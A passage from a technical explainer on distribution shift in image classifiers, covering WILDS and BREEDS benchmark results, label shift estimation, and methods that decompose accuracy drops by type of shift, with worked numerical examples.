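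Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which the shift substantially lowered the performance of standard models. They left out other real shifts they examined, such as a change of location for models that recognize objects from a car, because performance hardly dropped. WILDS therefore shows how much a new camera or hospital can lower performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

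The table gives their baseline scores, from the version they published in 2021.

| Dataset | New in testing | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| FMoW | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
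| PovertyMap | Countries | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The in-distribution scores for iWildCam and Camelyon17 come from testing on additional images from the training domains, while the other three come from models trained partly on data like the test set.

### iWildCam: new places and different animals

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a burst of photographs when something moves in front of them. iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 such cameras, in 182 classes. About a third of the photographs are in the class "empty". Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing.

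Cameras differ in background, lighting and angle, and in which animals regularly pass them, so new cameras change both the images and the class proportions. Covariate shift is a good description, because ecologists labelled the photographs by looking at them, and the background doesn't change which species an animal is. There is also a label shift, but not a pure one, because ocelots also look different at the new cameras. Correcting the class proportions would therefore solve only part of the problem.

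Some ecologists gave every photograph in a burst the same species label, even if the animal had already left the frame, while others labelled each photograph separately. The probability that an empty frame is labelled "empty" therefore depends on who labelled it. The cameras were randomly split between training and testing, so both practices appear in each, and this noise limits the achievable score without causing much of the drop.

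The test cameras come from the same population as the training cameras. The shift exists because the 243 training cameras cover only a small sample of the places where a camera could stand, so adding more should reduce it. The number of photographs per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194, so a few cameras with many photographs can largely determine the class proportions of a whole test set.

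A classifier trained on such data can learn to associate a particular clearing with a particular animal. This correlation is spurious, because the clearing never appears in the test set and similar clearings elsewhere attract other species. Koh and colleagues think this kind of overfitting may account for the drop.

The score itself also responds to class proportions. For one species, let TP be the number of its photographs that the classifier identifies correctly, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other photographs that it assigns to the species. Then

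F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro F1 is the plain average over the species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of ocelots and mistakes 1% of all other photographs for ocelots. If ocelots make up 3% of 10,000 photographs, TP is 240, FN is 60 and FP is 97, which gives an F1 of 75 on the scale of the table. If they make up 0.5%, the F1 is 42, even though the classifier recognizes ocelots just as well as before.

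Average accuracy on iWildCam fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, while macro F1 fell by 16 points. This suggests that the losses were mostly among rarer species, although accuracy also depends on how many photographs are empty, and some species occur in only one of the test sets. When Koh and colleagues gave every class equal weight in training, macro F1 at the new cameras dropped further, to 26.2.

### Camelyon17: one unusual hospital

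Camelyon17 consists of small patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The training data come from three of the hospitals, the validation data from a fourth and the test data from the fifth.

Koh and colleagues sampled the patches so that half of those in every set show tumour, which removes label shift. Since the images still differ between sets, the shift must be class-conditional.

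Most of the gap probably comes from staining. Laboratories dye tissue before imaging it, and the resulting colours vary between hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on a variant of the dataset, made from the same slides, in which altering the colours of training images to imitate stain variation closed the gap. This is better evidence than a visible difference in colour, because it shows that the gap disappears when the classifier is no longer sensitive to staining. However, with only ten slides per hospital, differences between patients and tumours could still contribute.

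Covariate shift is also a reasonable description, although the label of a patch that is ambiguous on its own comes partly from evidence that the classifier doesn't have. Pathologists marked the tumours on whole slides, where they could see the surrounding tissue and four times as much detail in each dimension as the patches contain.

The 23-point drop is not typical of a new hospital, because Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital whose patches looked the most distinctive. Accuracy at the validation hospital, which was also absent from training, was 84.9%, a drop of only 8 points, though they used that hospital to decide when to stop training. The in-distribution score probably overestimates accuracy on new patients, because it was measured on patches from the same slides as the training patches.

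The results at the test hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. The training data evidently didn't determine how a network would treat unfamiliar stains, so a single run could make a method look better or worse by chance. Koh and colleagues therefore require ten runs for entries on the Camelyon17 leaderboard.

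Balancing the classes makes the cause of the drop clearer but removes a problem that a hospital would face when tumour patches are rare. If a classifier detects 90% of tumour patches and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones, 90% of the patches it flags contain tumour when the classes are balanced. That share falls to about 8% when only 1% of all patches contain tumour.

### RxRx1: a label that nobody read off the image

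RxRx1 contains microscope images of human cells from an experiment that the company Recursion repeated in 51 batches. In each batch, the laboratory treated cells in separate wells with 1,138 small RNA molecules, each designed to suppress one gene, and left some wells untreated. The classifier learns to identify the treatment from 33 batches and is tested on 14 others. Slight differences in temperature, humidity or reagents between batches can change how the cells look.

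Every batch contains nearly every treatment, most of them once, so the class proportions hardly change and the shift is class-conditional. The label records which treatment the laboratory put in the well, and the treatment's effect is often too subtle to see. P(Y|X) can therefore change between batches even though the records are accurate and each treatment is equally common.

Koh and colleagues point out that a batch effect can resemble a treatment. For example, a richer growth medium makes cells multiply, and a treatment may do the same. Suppose crowded cells appear in 80% of wells with a growth-promoting treatment and in 5% of wells with a neutral one. If the two treatments are equally common, an image of crowded cells comes from the growth-promoting treatment with probability 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. In a batch with a richer medium, the shares might be 95% and 60%, which would lower the probability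 to 0.95/1.55, or 0.61. Covariate shift would leave this probability unchanged, so the term doesn't fit such images. A classifier could correct for the medium if it were also given images of untreated wells from the same batch, but it can't do so from a single image.

The best entrants in an earlier public competition named the treatments almost perfectly in the same test batches, so the low accuracy does not mean that the images contain little information. Those entrants had larger images with six colour channels instead of three, and labels for the control wells in the test batches. Some also used the fact that each treatment normally occurs once per batch. Their programs chose the assignment of treatments to wells that had the highest total score without using any treatment twice. This works only because the class proportions are known in advance.

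RxRx1 also has a subpopulation shift between its validation and test sets. It includes four types of human cell, and the baseline did worst on the type with the least training data. The baseline's overall accuracy was 19.4% on the validation set, where that type is more common, and 29.9% on the test set. Both sets contain only batches that were not in the training data, so the mix of cell types can affect accuracy as much as the batch effects that the benchmark is meant to test.

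### FMoW: new years and the worst region

FMoW contains satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The main score is the classifier's lowest accuracy across five regions.

That score has a simple relation to subpopulation shift. If A_r is the accuracy in region r and only the proportions q_r of the regions change, overall accuracy is

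Σ q_r A_r, summed over the regions r,

which can never be lower than the smallest A_r. Worst-region accuracy is therefore the accuracy under the least favourable mix of regions, when all the images come from the hardest one.

| Region | Accuracy on images from before 2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
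| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

On the earlier images, a change in the mix of regions would hardly have affected overall accuracy, because even the worst region was close to the average of 59.7%. The mix matters on the later images because accuracy in Africa fell sharply. Africa and Oceania have the fewest training images, but the classifier did best in those two regions before 2013, so a lack of training images can't be the whole explanation. Something else about the African images changed between the two periods, perhaps the mix of categories, the look of the buildings or the choice of places to photograph, but the accuracies alone don't show which.

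When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%. This recovered much of the loss, so it is unlikely that the later African images are simply too hard to classify.

In FMoW, P(X) clearly changes because buildings and landscapes change, and P(Y) may change too. Whether P(Y|X) changes is harder to judge because the categories describe what a building is for. If large flat roofs usually belong to factories in one region and to shopping malls in another, a change in the mix of regions changes the probability of each label for such a roof. The training and test images show different locations, so the benchmark does not track changes in how individual buildings are used.

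### PovertyMap: where concept shift is plausible

PovertyMap has 19,669 satellite images from 23 countries. The label is an index of household assets from surveys, and the test countries don't appear in training. Because the label is a number, Koh and colleagues measure the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, separately for urban and rural areas, and report the lower of the two. This correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.45. Its square is the share of the variation in wealth that a linear function of the predictions would account for, so that share fell from 36% to 20%.

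Concept shift is more plausible here than in the other datasets. A metal roof may be a sign of wealth in a country where metal is expensive, but a poor sign of it in a country where the government subsidizes metal. P(Y|X) would then differ between the two countries, and because the labels come from surveys, no annotation rule can keep it constant.

The drop doesn't prove that this happened. A new country may also have landscapes and building materials that the training images lack, and a model can fail on those even if similar villages are equally wealthy everywhere.

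Correlation also does not detect the simplest concept shift. If every village in the test countries is one unit richer than the model predicts, the correlation is unaffected. An aid programme that ranks villages by need could still use the predictions, but one that pays every village below a fixed threshold would pay too many. If the error differs between the test countries, the correlation across all of them falls.

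### Attempts to close the gaps

Koh and colleagues tested three training methods that use the domain labels. CORAL gives the network's internal features a similar mean and covariance in every domain. Invariant risk minimization looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training domain. In 15 comparisons across these five datasets, the only improvement over ordinary training was on iWildCam, where CORAL raised macro F1 from 31.0 to 32.8.

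These results differ from what the type of shift would lead us to expect. Matching features across domains makes sense for hospitals that differ in staining. It makes less sense for cameras that photograph different animals, because images of only impalas should produce different features from images of only turkeys. Yet CORAL lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, the hospital dataset, by 11 points. A correction may not work even when its assumptions suit the type of shift, though knowing the type can still rule out corrections whose assumptions fail.

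Group DRO did help on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments in which every test group also appears in the training data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

The 2021 baselines for these five datasets were ResNet and DenseNet networks, so their scores don't show what current models can achieve. Developers build many newer classifiers by fine-tuning a large pre-trained model such as CLIP. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, note that fine-tuning usually improves accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set but often lowers it on shifted data. In their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning removed about 80% of the visual features that CLIP had used. Fine-tuning with a penalty on adding new features preserved more of the original ones, and it matched or exceeded the best earlier methods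 on ImageNet and its associated shift benchmarks.

According to *WildIng* (2026), wildlife classifiers built on large pre-trained models perform well in the places they were trained on but still often perform poorly in new ones.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a camera-trap system with a much higher macro F1 than the 31.0 on iWildCam. It scored 0.902, or 90.2 on the scale used for iWildCam, on datasets from outside its training distribution, though the two scores can't be compared directly because the species and test data are different. Its accuracy was between 89% and 91% in desert, savanna and woodland. A separate program, MegaDetector, first draws a box around the animal, and the classifier then identifies what is inside it. This removes most of the background, which would help if classifiers associate backgrounds with species.

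Koh and colleagues left MegaDetector out of their baselines, partly because its training data are not public. Many of the photographs in WILDS were already public, so when a model was trained on undisclosed web images, a user can't be sure that none of them came from the test cameras.

### BREEDS: new kinds of a familiar class

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, built tests of subpopulation shift by merging ImageNet classes into broader ones. A "dog" class might contain poodles and terriers in training and Dalmatians in testing.

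They took the broader classes, or superclasses, from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. They first edited the hierarchy by hand because it groups many things that don't look alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both "coverings". For each superclass, they drew a fixed number of ImageNet classes and divided them at random between training and testing. The four tasks have 13 superclasses with 20 subclasses each, 30 with 8, 17 with 4, and 26 with 4.

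Because the number of subclasses is fixed, the superclasses stay in roughly equal proportions and there is little label shift. The shift is class-conditional because the appearance of each superclass changes. It is also a covariate shift, because a Dalmatian is still a dog under the labeling rule used in training.

The test subclasses in BREEDS are absent from the training data. The share of Dalmatians among the dogs, for example, rises from zero, so no reweighting of the training images can produce the test distribution. In the terms of WILDS, this is domain generalization with the subclass as the domain, although BREEDS calls it subpopulation shift. Santurkar and colleagues mention a milder version in which the same subclasses appear in training and test at different frequencies, which would be a subpopulation shift in the strict sense.

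Standard networks lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases. More accurate networks generally lost a smaller share. Retraining just the last layer on images of the new subclasses recovered only part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the features learned by the earlier layers were also inadequate.

People lost very little accuracy. Annotators saw labelled training images from two superclasses, without the superclass names, and sorted test images into the two groups. The result confirms that the superclasses make visual sense, but it doesn't measure how well people generalize to unknown subclasses, because most annotators had presumably seen subclasses such as Dalmatians before. Their task was also easier, since they chose between two groups while the networks chose among 13 or more.

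The networks in these experiments learned only from the training subclasses. A model pre-trained on all of ImageNet has already been trained on the test subclasses too, so the test is much less of a shift for that model.

### Which kinds of subpopulation shift can be corrected

Other researchers divide subpopulation shift by what is unequal in the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split an image into core features c, which identify the class, and an attribute a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

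P(y|x) = [P(c|y) / P(c)] × [P(a|y,c) / P(a|c)] × P(y).

The first factor stays the same by assumption. The second measures how much more likely the attribute makes the class, and the third is the class's share of the data.

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and 90% of the cows but 10% of the camels stand on grass. If an animal is so blurred that its shape fits both equally well, the overall probability of grass is 0.5. The second factor for a cow on grass is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability of "cow" from 0.5 to 0.9. In a test set where both animals stand on grass equally often, the factor is 1 and the correct probability of "cow" is 0.5.

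In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use a similar model and largely the same definitions. They assume that the joint distribution of labels and attributes changes while the distribution of images for each combination stays the same. This is subpopulation shift in the strict sense as long as every combination occurs in training.

| Kind in Yang and colleagues | Training data | Closest shift in Wiles and colleagues | Gain from rebalancing the classifier |
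|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with a class | Spurious correlation | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | An attribute is rare | Low-data drift | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | A class is rare | No separate category | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute is absent | Unseen data shift | −0.4 |

The last column shows the change in worst-group accuracy, averaged over the datasets in which each kind of shift dominates, after Yang and colleagues trained a network normally and then retrained only its final classifier. They balanced the retraining data by group, or by class where the groups were unknown. Rebalancing helped when the network had already learned the right features but gave them the wrong weight, as when it relied on grass to recognize cows. It did nothing for attributes absent from the training data, just as reweighting fails outside the support of that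 data.

Their wider comparison covered 20 training methods, 12 datasets of images and text, and more than 10,000 models. The methods improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations and class imbalance, but they helped little under attribute imbalance and did not help consistently with attribute generalization. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living-17, one of the BREEDS tasks, the same method lowered it from 27.7% to 26.3%, although another method reached 33.1%.

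Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their positive predictions for some class were wrong. A hospital that chose a chest X-ray model by worst-group accuracy alone might therefore get more false alarms.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets: four of simple or artificial objects, plus Camelyon17 and iWildCam. They varied the three shifts separately and found that no method was best in every case. Pre-training on ImageNet and altering the training images often helped, but methods designed for domain generalization brought limited gains. Pre-training helped less on the two real datasets than on the artificial ones, so the average over all six overstates its value for a new hospital or camera.

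Whether a change to the training images helps can depend on the dataset. Random colour changes were essential on two of the artificial sets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. By contrast, the stain-specific colour changes that closed the gap in earlier work imitate how the hospitals' slides vary. Wiles and colleagues concluded that changes to training images work best when they approximate how real images vary, which a developer has to know or learn from the data.

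## Measuring how much each type of shift contributes to an accuracy drop

Most of the benchmarks described so far change several things at once, so the drop in accuracy combines their effects. An evaluator can divide the drop among types of shift, sometimes without labelling new images. But the result depends on the baseline accuracy and on the variables used to describe the images.

### Choosing the accuracy to compare with

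Accuracy drops are usually measured against accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution. Accuracy may drop because the classifier fails to generalize, or because the test images are harder for every classifier, including one trained on similar images. Suppose a classifier trained at hospital A correctly labels 93% of A's slides and 80% of hospital B's. If B's slides are faded, and a classifier trained at B correctly labels only 82% of them, difficulty accounts for 11 of the 13 percentage points lost, and better generalization could recover only about two.

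Koh and colleagues therefore argue for measuring in-distribution performance on the test distribution. The most direct way is to train a second classifier entirely on images from that distribution, but there are often too few labelled images. In their mixed-to-test comparison, the second classifier is trained on images from both distributions, and both classifiers are evaluated on the same test set. The two training sets should be the same size, so that the second classifier doesn't benefit from more data.

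The choice makes a large difference on FMoW, the satellite dataset. Accuracy in the worst region was 26 points lower on the later images than on the earlier ones. The mixed-to-test gap was only 16 points, because a network trained partly on later images reached 48.6%, compared with 32.3% for the network trained only on earlier ones. The other 10 points seem to come from the later images being harder in the worst region, but some could still be a failure to generalize. Half of the second network's training images came from the earlier period, and a network trained only on later images might have done better.

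For Camelyon17, the hospital dataset, the in-distribution score comes from the training hospitals, so it doesn't show whether the test hospital's patches are harder to classify. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network pre-trained on ImageNet, with ordinary training on the standard split, reached 94.7% on the test hospital, compared with 70.3% for the WILDS baseline. The network wasn't trained on any patches from that hospital, so their difficulty explains little or none of the 23-point drop.

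### Estimating label shift without new labels

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduced black-box shift estimation, which finds the new class proportions from a classifier's predictions. The evaluator first uses labelled held-out images to measure how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Under label shift, images of each class look the same as before, so these rates still hold. If ŷ is the classifier's answer, p refers to the training distribution and q to the new one, then

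q(ŷ=i) = Σ p(ŷ=i | y=j) q(y=j), summed over the classes j.

The left-hand side is the share of new images that receive answer i, which the evaluator can count. The only unknowns are the new class proportions q(y=j), and there is one equation for each class.

Consider again the sign that appears in 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a classifier that calls an image diseased whenever the sign is present. If it calls 38% of new images diseased, the prevalence π satisfies

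0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.38,

so π is 0.28/0.7, or 0.40. If the training prevalence was 0.10, a developer who retrains the classifier should give each diseased image a weight of 0.40/0.10, or 4, and each healthy image a weight of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67.

The estimate can also be used to calculate how much the label shift lowers accuracy. The classifier is right on 80% of diseased images and 90% of healthy ones, which gives an overall accuracy of 89% at the old prevalence and 86% at the new one. If its accuracy on a labelled sample of the new images is 76%, label shift accounts for 3 of the 13 points lost, and the other 10 must come from something else.

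The classifier's predictions must distinguish the classes, but they need not be accurate or well calibrated. Formally, Lipton and colleagues require the confusion matrix, the table of how often each prediction occurs with each true class, to be invertible. With two classes, the error in estimated prevalence is the error in the measured share of positive predictions divided by the difference between the true and false positive rates. A two-point error in the share becomes an error of about three points in prevalence when those rates are 0.8 and 0.1, and 20 points when they are 0.5 and 0.4. The method also requires every class in the new data to occur in the training data.

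If the appearance of the classes changes, the old rates no longer apply. Suppose the prevalence stays at 10%, but artefacts from a new scanner raise the false positive rate from 10% to a third. The classifier then calls 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 38% of images diseased, as in the earlier case. The evaluator again estimates a prevalence of 40%, four times the true value, and expects an accuracy of 86% when it is 68%. The evaluator can't detect the error from this calculation, because any share of positive predictions between 10% and 80% is consistent with some prevalence.

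An evaluator can detect the mistake by using more detailed predictions. Suppose a model gives a confident positive answer for 70% of diseased images and a hesitant one for 10%, and gives each kind of answer for 5% of healthy images. At a prevalence of 40%, 31% of all images would receive a confident positive and 7% a hesitant one. If all the extra false positives are hesitant, the evaluator will instead see 11.5% and 26.5%. A change in prevalence alone could not raise the share of hesitant positives above 10%, so the images themselves must have changed.

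*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz and colleagues, aims to distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in image characteristics without using labels. Unlabelled images aren't enough to detect every type of shift, because a new diagnostic guideline can change the labels without changing the images.

### Separating a change in images from a change in labels

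An evaluator who has labels for some of the test images can measure the effect of a change in P(Y|X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) measures it with a method called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), which compares the classifier's error rates on the same kinds of images under the training and test distributions. This requires kinds of images that occur in both.

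For this comparison they construct a shared distribution S. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of image x in training and testing, the density of S is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The shared distribution is high where an image is common in both the training and test distributions, and zero where the image is absent from either. Let R_P(x) be the classifier's error rate on images like x when the labels follow the training distribution, and R_Q(x) the rate when they follow the test distribution. The total rise in error is the sum of three parts.

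| Part of the drop | How to calculate it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar images | Average R_P over S, minus average R_P over training images | Reweight the training data |
| Changed labels | Average of R_Q − R_P over S | Collect new labels, or give the model more information |
| Unfamiliar images | Average R_Q over test images, minus average R_Q over S | Collect and label such images |

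A hypothetical classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when a camera network expands to new sites. Its training images were taken in daylight or at dusk, but half of the test images were taken at night.

| | Daylight | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of test images | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of the shared distribution | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Error rate with training labels | 8% | 18% | Undefined |
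| Error rate with test labels | 10% | 20% | 42% |

The average error is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10% on the training distribution. It is 14% on the shared distribution with training labels, 16% on the shared distribution with test labels, and 30% on the test distribution. Harder familiar images therefore account for 4 points of the drop, changed labels for 2 and unfamiliar images for 14, so the developer should start by collecting night images.

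The evaluator can't sample from the shared distribution directly, so they approximate it by weighting real images. Each training image gets a weight proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and each test image gets a weight proportional to p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). A daylight training image gets 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, a dusk training image gets 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and night images get zero.

The evaluator can estimate the weights without estimating the densities, by training a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the training set or the test set. The weight of a training image is the probability that an image like it came from the test set, if the two sets are pooled in equal numbers. These weights can't exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas ordinary reweighting can give very large weights to images that are rare in training.

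### What the three parts can and cannot establish

The 14 points for unfamiliar images in the example may include a change in the labelling rule. Night images have only test labels, so there are no training labels to compare them with. If annotators at the new sites had stricter rules for animals in the dark, the resulting errors would count towards the 14 points. The 2 points for changed labels cover only daylight and dusk images.

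The division also depends on the choice of shared distribution. If the evaluator instead makes the density of S proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the three parts become 4.7, 2 and 13.3 points. Cai and colleagues tried several choices and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

They tested the method on census data, where they knew the cause of each drop. A model trained in West Virginia to predict employment from demographic data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to changes in how employment relates to the demographic data, 0.8 to a larger share of hard-to-predict people among those similar to the training population, and 1.4 to people unlike that population. Each estimate had a standard error of about a point or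 less. After they added education to the data, a model trained in West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland.

In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population. The method correctly attributed almost the whole drop, 17.2 points, to unfamiliar people. When the training data instead covered all ages but overrepresented young people, the three parts were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points. Reweighting those data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. So the "unfamiliar" part can include cases that are only uncommon in the training data, and reweighting may be enough for them.

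The Maryland result also shows that a large "changed labels" part does not prove concept shift, because a variable missing from X, such as education, can also change P(Y|X).

Label shift also changes P(Y|X), and DISDE's results can be confusing when it occurs. In the earlier clinic example, the classifier loses 3 points of accuracy when the prevalence rises from 10% to 40%. Decomposing this drop by whether the sign is present attributes 4.0 points to harder familiar images, −1.4 to changed labels and 0.4 to unfamiliar images. A reader couldn't tell from these numbers that only the prevalence had changed.

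An evaluator can avoid this by using the label Y in place of X. Cai and colleagues note that this makes the method a test for label shift. The middle part then compares the error rates within each class. In the clinic example these haven't changed, so the middle part is zero and the change in class proportions accounts for the full 3 points. ImageNet-C has the same class proportions as the clean set, so the whole drop would fall in the middle part. The useful decomposition depends on how the data arose, as does the choice of how to factorize P(X,Y).

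### Measurements on 169 pairs of tabular datasets

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to census and traffic data from different places and years, with 169 possible pairs of training and test distributions. They found that changes in P(Y|X) caused most of the large drops, but their figures for this differ within the paper. In the introduction, they attribute 80% of the drops of more than 8 points "primarily" to such changes. In the later analysis, these changes account for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs, and for more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%.

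The introduction doesn't define "primarily". The figures agree if it means a share somewhere between 50% and 60%, although the 80% could also be rough or outdated. If "primarily" has its ordinary meaning of more than half, 87.2% is the figure to use.

It is also unclear how many pairs these percentages cover. Liu and colleagues write as if all 169 pairs had drops of more than 8 points, but 147 of 169 is 87.0% and 148 is 87.6%, so no number of pairs gives 87.2%. Both percentages in the later analysis would fit a total of 47, 94 or 141 pairs, so probably only some of the 169 possible pairs had drops that large.

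Their results also suggest that a poor linear fit between training-distribution accuracy and test accuracy is a simple warning sign of large changes in P(Y|X). They plotted the two accuracies for 22 training methods, each with many settings, and fitted a straight line. In five examples where changes in P(Y|X) caused at least 60% of the accuracy drop, the line explained between 4% and 51% of the variation in test accuracy. In two examples where these changes caused 13% or none of the drop, it explained 75% and 84%. When changes in P(Y|X) are large, a model's accuracy on the training distribution is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

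When many classifiers' accuracies on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, were plotted against their accuracies on the original, a straight line fitted well. By analogy with the tabular results, this is mild evidence against a large change in P(Y|X). Such a change also seems less likely when annotators label images by eye. The comparison with the tabular results is loose because the image classifiers covered a wide range of accuracies, which makes a straight line fit better.

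### Why images require learned features

DISDE is harder to apply to images because two collections seldom overlap at the level of pixels. A network trained to tell photographs from drawings, for example, will do so almost perfectly. Nearly all images then get weights close to zero, which leaves no shared distribution on which to compare labels. A network may also separate two sets of photographs by an irrelevant detail, such as ObjectNet's red border if an evaluator forgets to remove it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition isn't valid without shared support.

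For FMoW, they therefore described each image by features φ(X), the values in the second-to-last layer of the land-use classifier. They compared an ordinary network with one trained by DANN. This method adds unlabelled images from the test distribution to the training data and pushes the network towards features that look the same in both distributions.

| Part of the drop, in points | Ordinary training | DANN |
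|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar images | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed labels, given the features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN made the features more alike, but the total drop hardly changed. Both networks were given the same images and labels, so the 5.3 points must depend partly on which information the network keeps.

Suppose satellite images show flat-roofed factories and shopping malls, and every mall has a large car park beside it while no factory does. Factories make up 80% of these buildings in training and 40% in testing. The probability of "factory" given the full image is still 0 or 1. But if the network's features represent the roof and not the car park, the probability of "factory" given the features falls from 0.8 to 0.4. An evaluator using those features would then find a change in how labels depend on them, even though each building's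 label still follows from its image by the same rule.

Features can also hide a real difference. If they leave out the colour of a tissue stain, slides from two hospitals may appear to overlap completely. Treating the "changed labels" part as concept shift therefore assumes that the features keep everything relevant to the label. Repeating the decomposition with features from several networks helps check whether a conclusion about the dataset depends on the choice of network.

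DISDE also works only for scores that are averages over individual images, such as accuracy. It can't directly decompose the macro F1 used for iWildCam or the worst-region accuracy used for FMoW. The 7-point drops in the table are drops in average accuracy, and they do little to explain why accuracy in Africa fell by 37 points.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues measure the shift in a dataset without using any classifier's accuracy. They assume that the labelling rule and the class proportions stay the same, and they separate features that determine the label from features that don't (z), such as the background.

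Diversity shift measures how much of the data has values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions:

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over all z where p(z) q(z) = 0.

Correlation shift covers the values of z that occur in both, and measures how far their relation to the label changes:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, where the integral is over all z with p(z) q(z) ≠ 0 and the sum is over the classes y.

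In the earlier example, the training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels on grass and the rest on sand. If half of each species is on grass and half on sand in testing, the probability of "cow" given grass falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the probability given sand rises from 0.1 to 0.5. This gives a correlation shift of 0.4 and no diversity shift. If half of the test animals were instead on snow, which never appears in training, the diversity shift would be 0.25.

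According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), diversity shift generalizes covariate shift, while correlation shift comes from a hidden variable linked to both the features and the label. Neither measures concept shift, since both definitions assume a fixed labelling rule.

To find z, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict whether an image comes from the training or the test set, given the image and its label. They keep eight features from this network and estimate the density of each set's images in that feature space. They count the difference between the densities towards diversity shift where one of them is almost zero, and measure correlation shift where neither is.

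The published estimates for ImageNetV2 are 0.01 ± 0.01 for diversity shift and 0.49 ± 0.10 for correlation shift. For Camelyon17, they are 1.07 ± 0.80 for diversity shift and 0.00 ± 0.00 for correlation shift. By these estimates, ImageNetV2 has almost entirely correlation shift and Camelyon17 almost entirely diversity shift, but both pairs of estimates should be interpreted with caution.

The value of 1.07 is impossible under the definition, since Ye and colleagues prove that both measures lie between 0 and 1. It must come from error in the estimated densities, and the large spread over five runs also suggests that the estimate is unstable. The problem also occurs on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On one split, the estimated diversity shift was 0.81 with one network and 2.68 with another.

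Correlation shift on Camelyon17 can be zero even if stain and tumour are related in a completely different way at the new hospital. By definition, each image counts towards only one of the two measures, so they can't add up to more than 1. If almost all the images have features that occur in only one of the two sets, correlation shift must be close to zero.

The ImageNetV2 estimate of 0.49 is higher than the 0.4 in the cow example, where the background lost all its value as a clue. That seems too high, since ImageNetV2 was built to copy the original dataset and Engstrom and colleagues traced most of its accuracy drop to biased selection. Sampling noise may explain part of the excess. The method estimates a separate density for each class, and ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class. Because the formula adds up absolute values, chance differences between such small samples don't cancel out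 and tend to raise the estimate. Repeating the calculation on the same images doesn't remove this bias.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version gave ImageNetV2 a correlation shift of 0.13. For DomainNet, the multi-style benchmark, the estimated diversity shift rose from 0.11 in that version to 0.43 in the final one, while the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.33 to 0.08. The dominant shift in DomainNet therefore changed from correlation to diversity.

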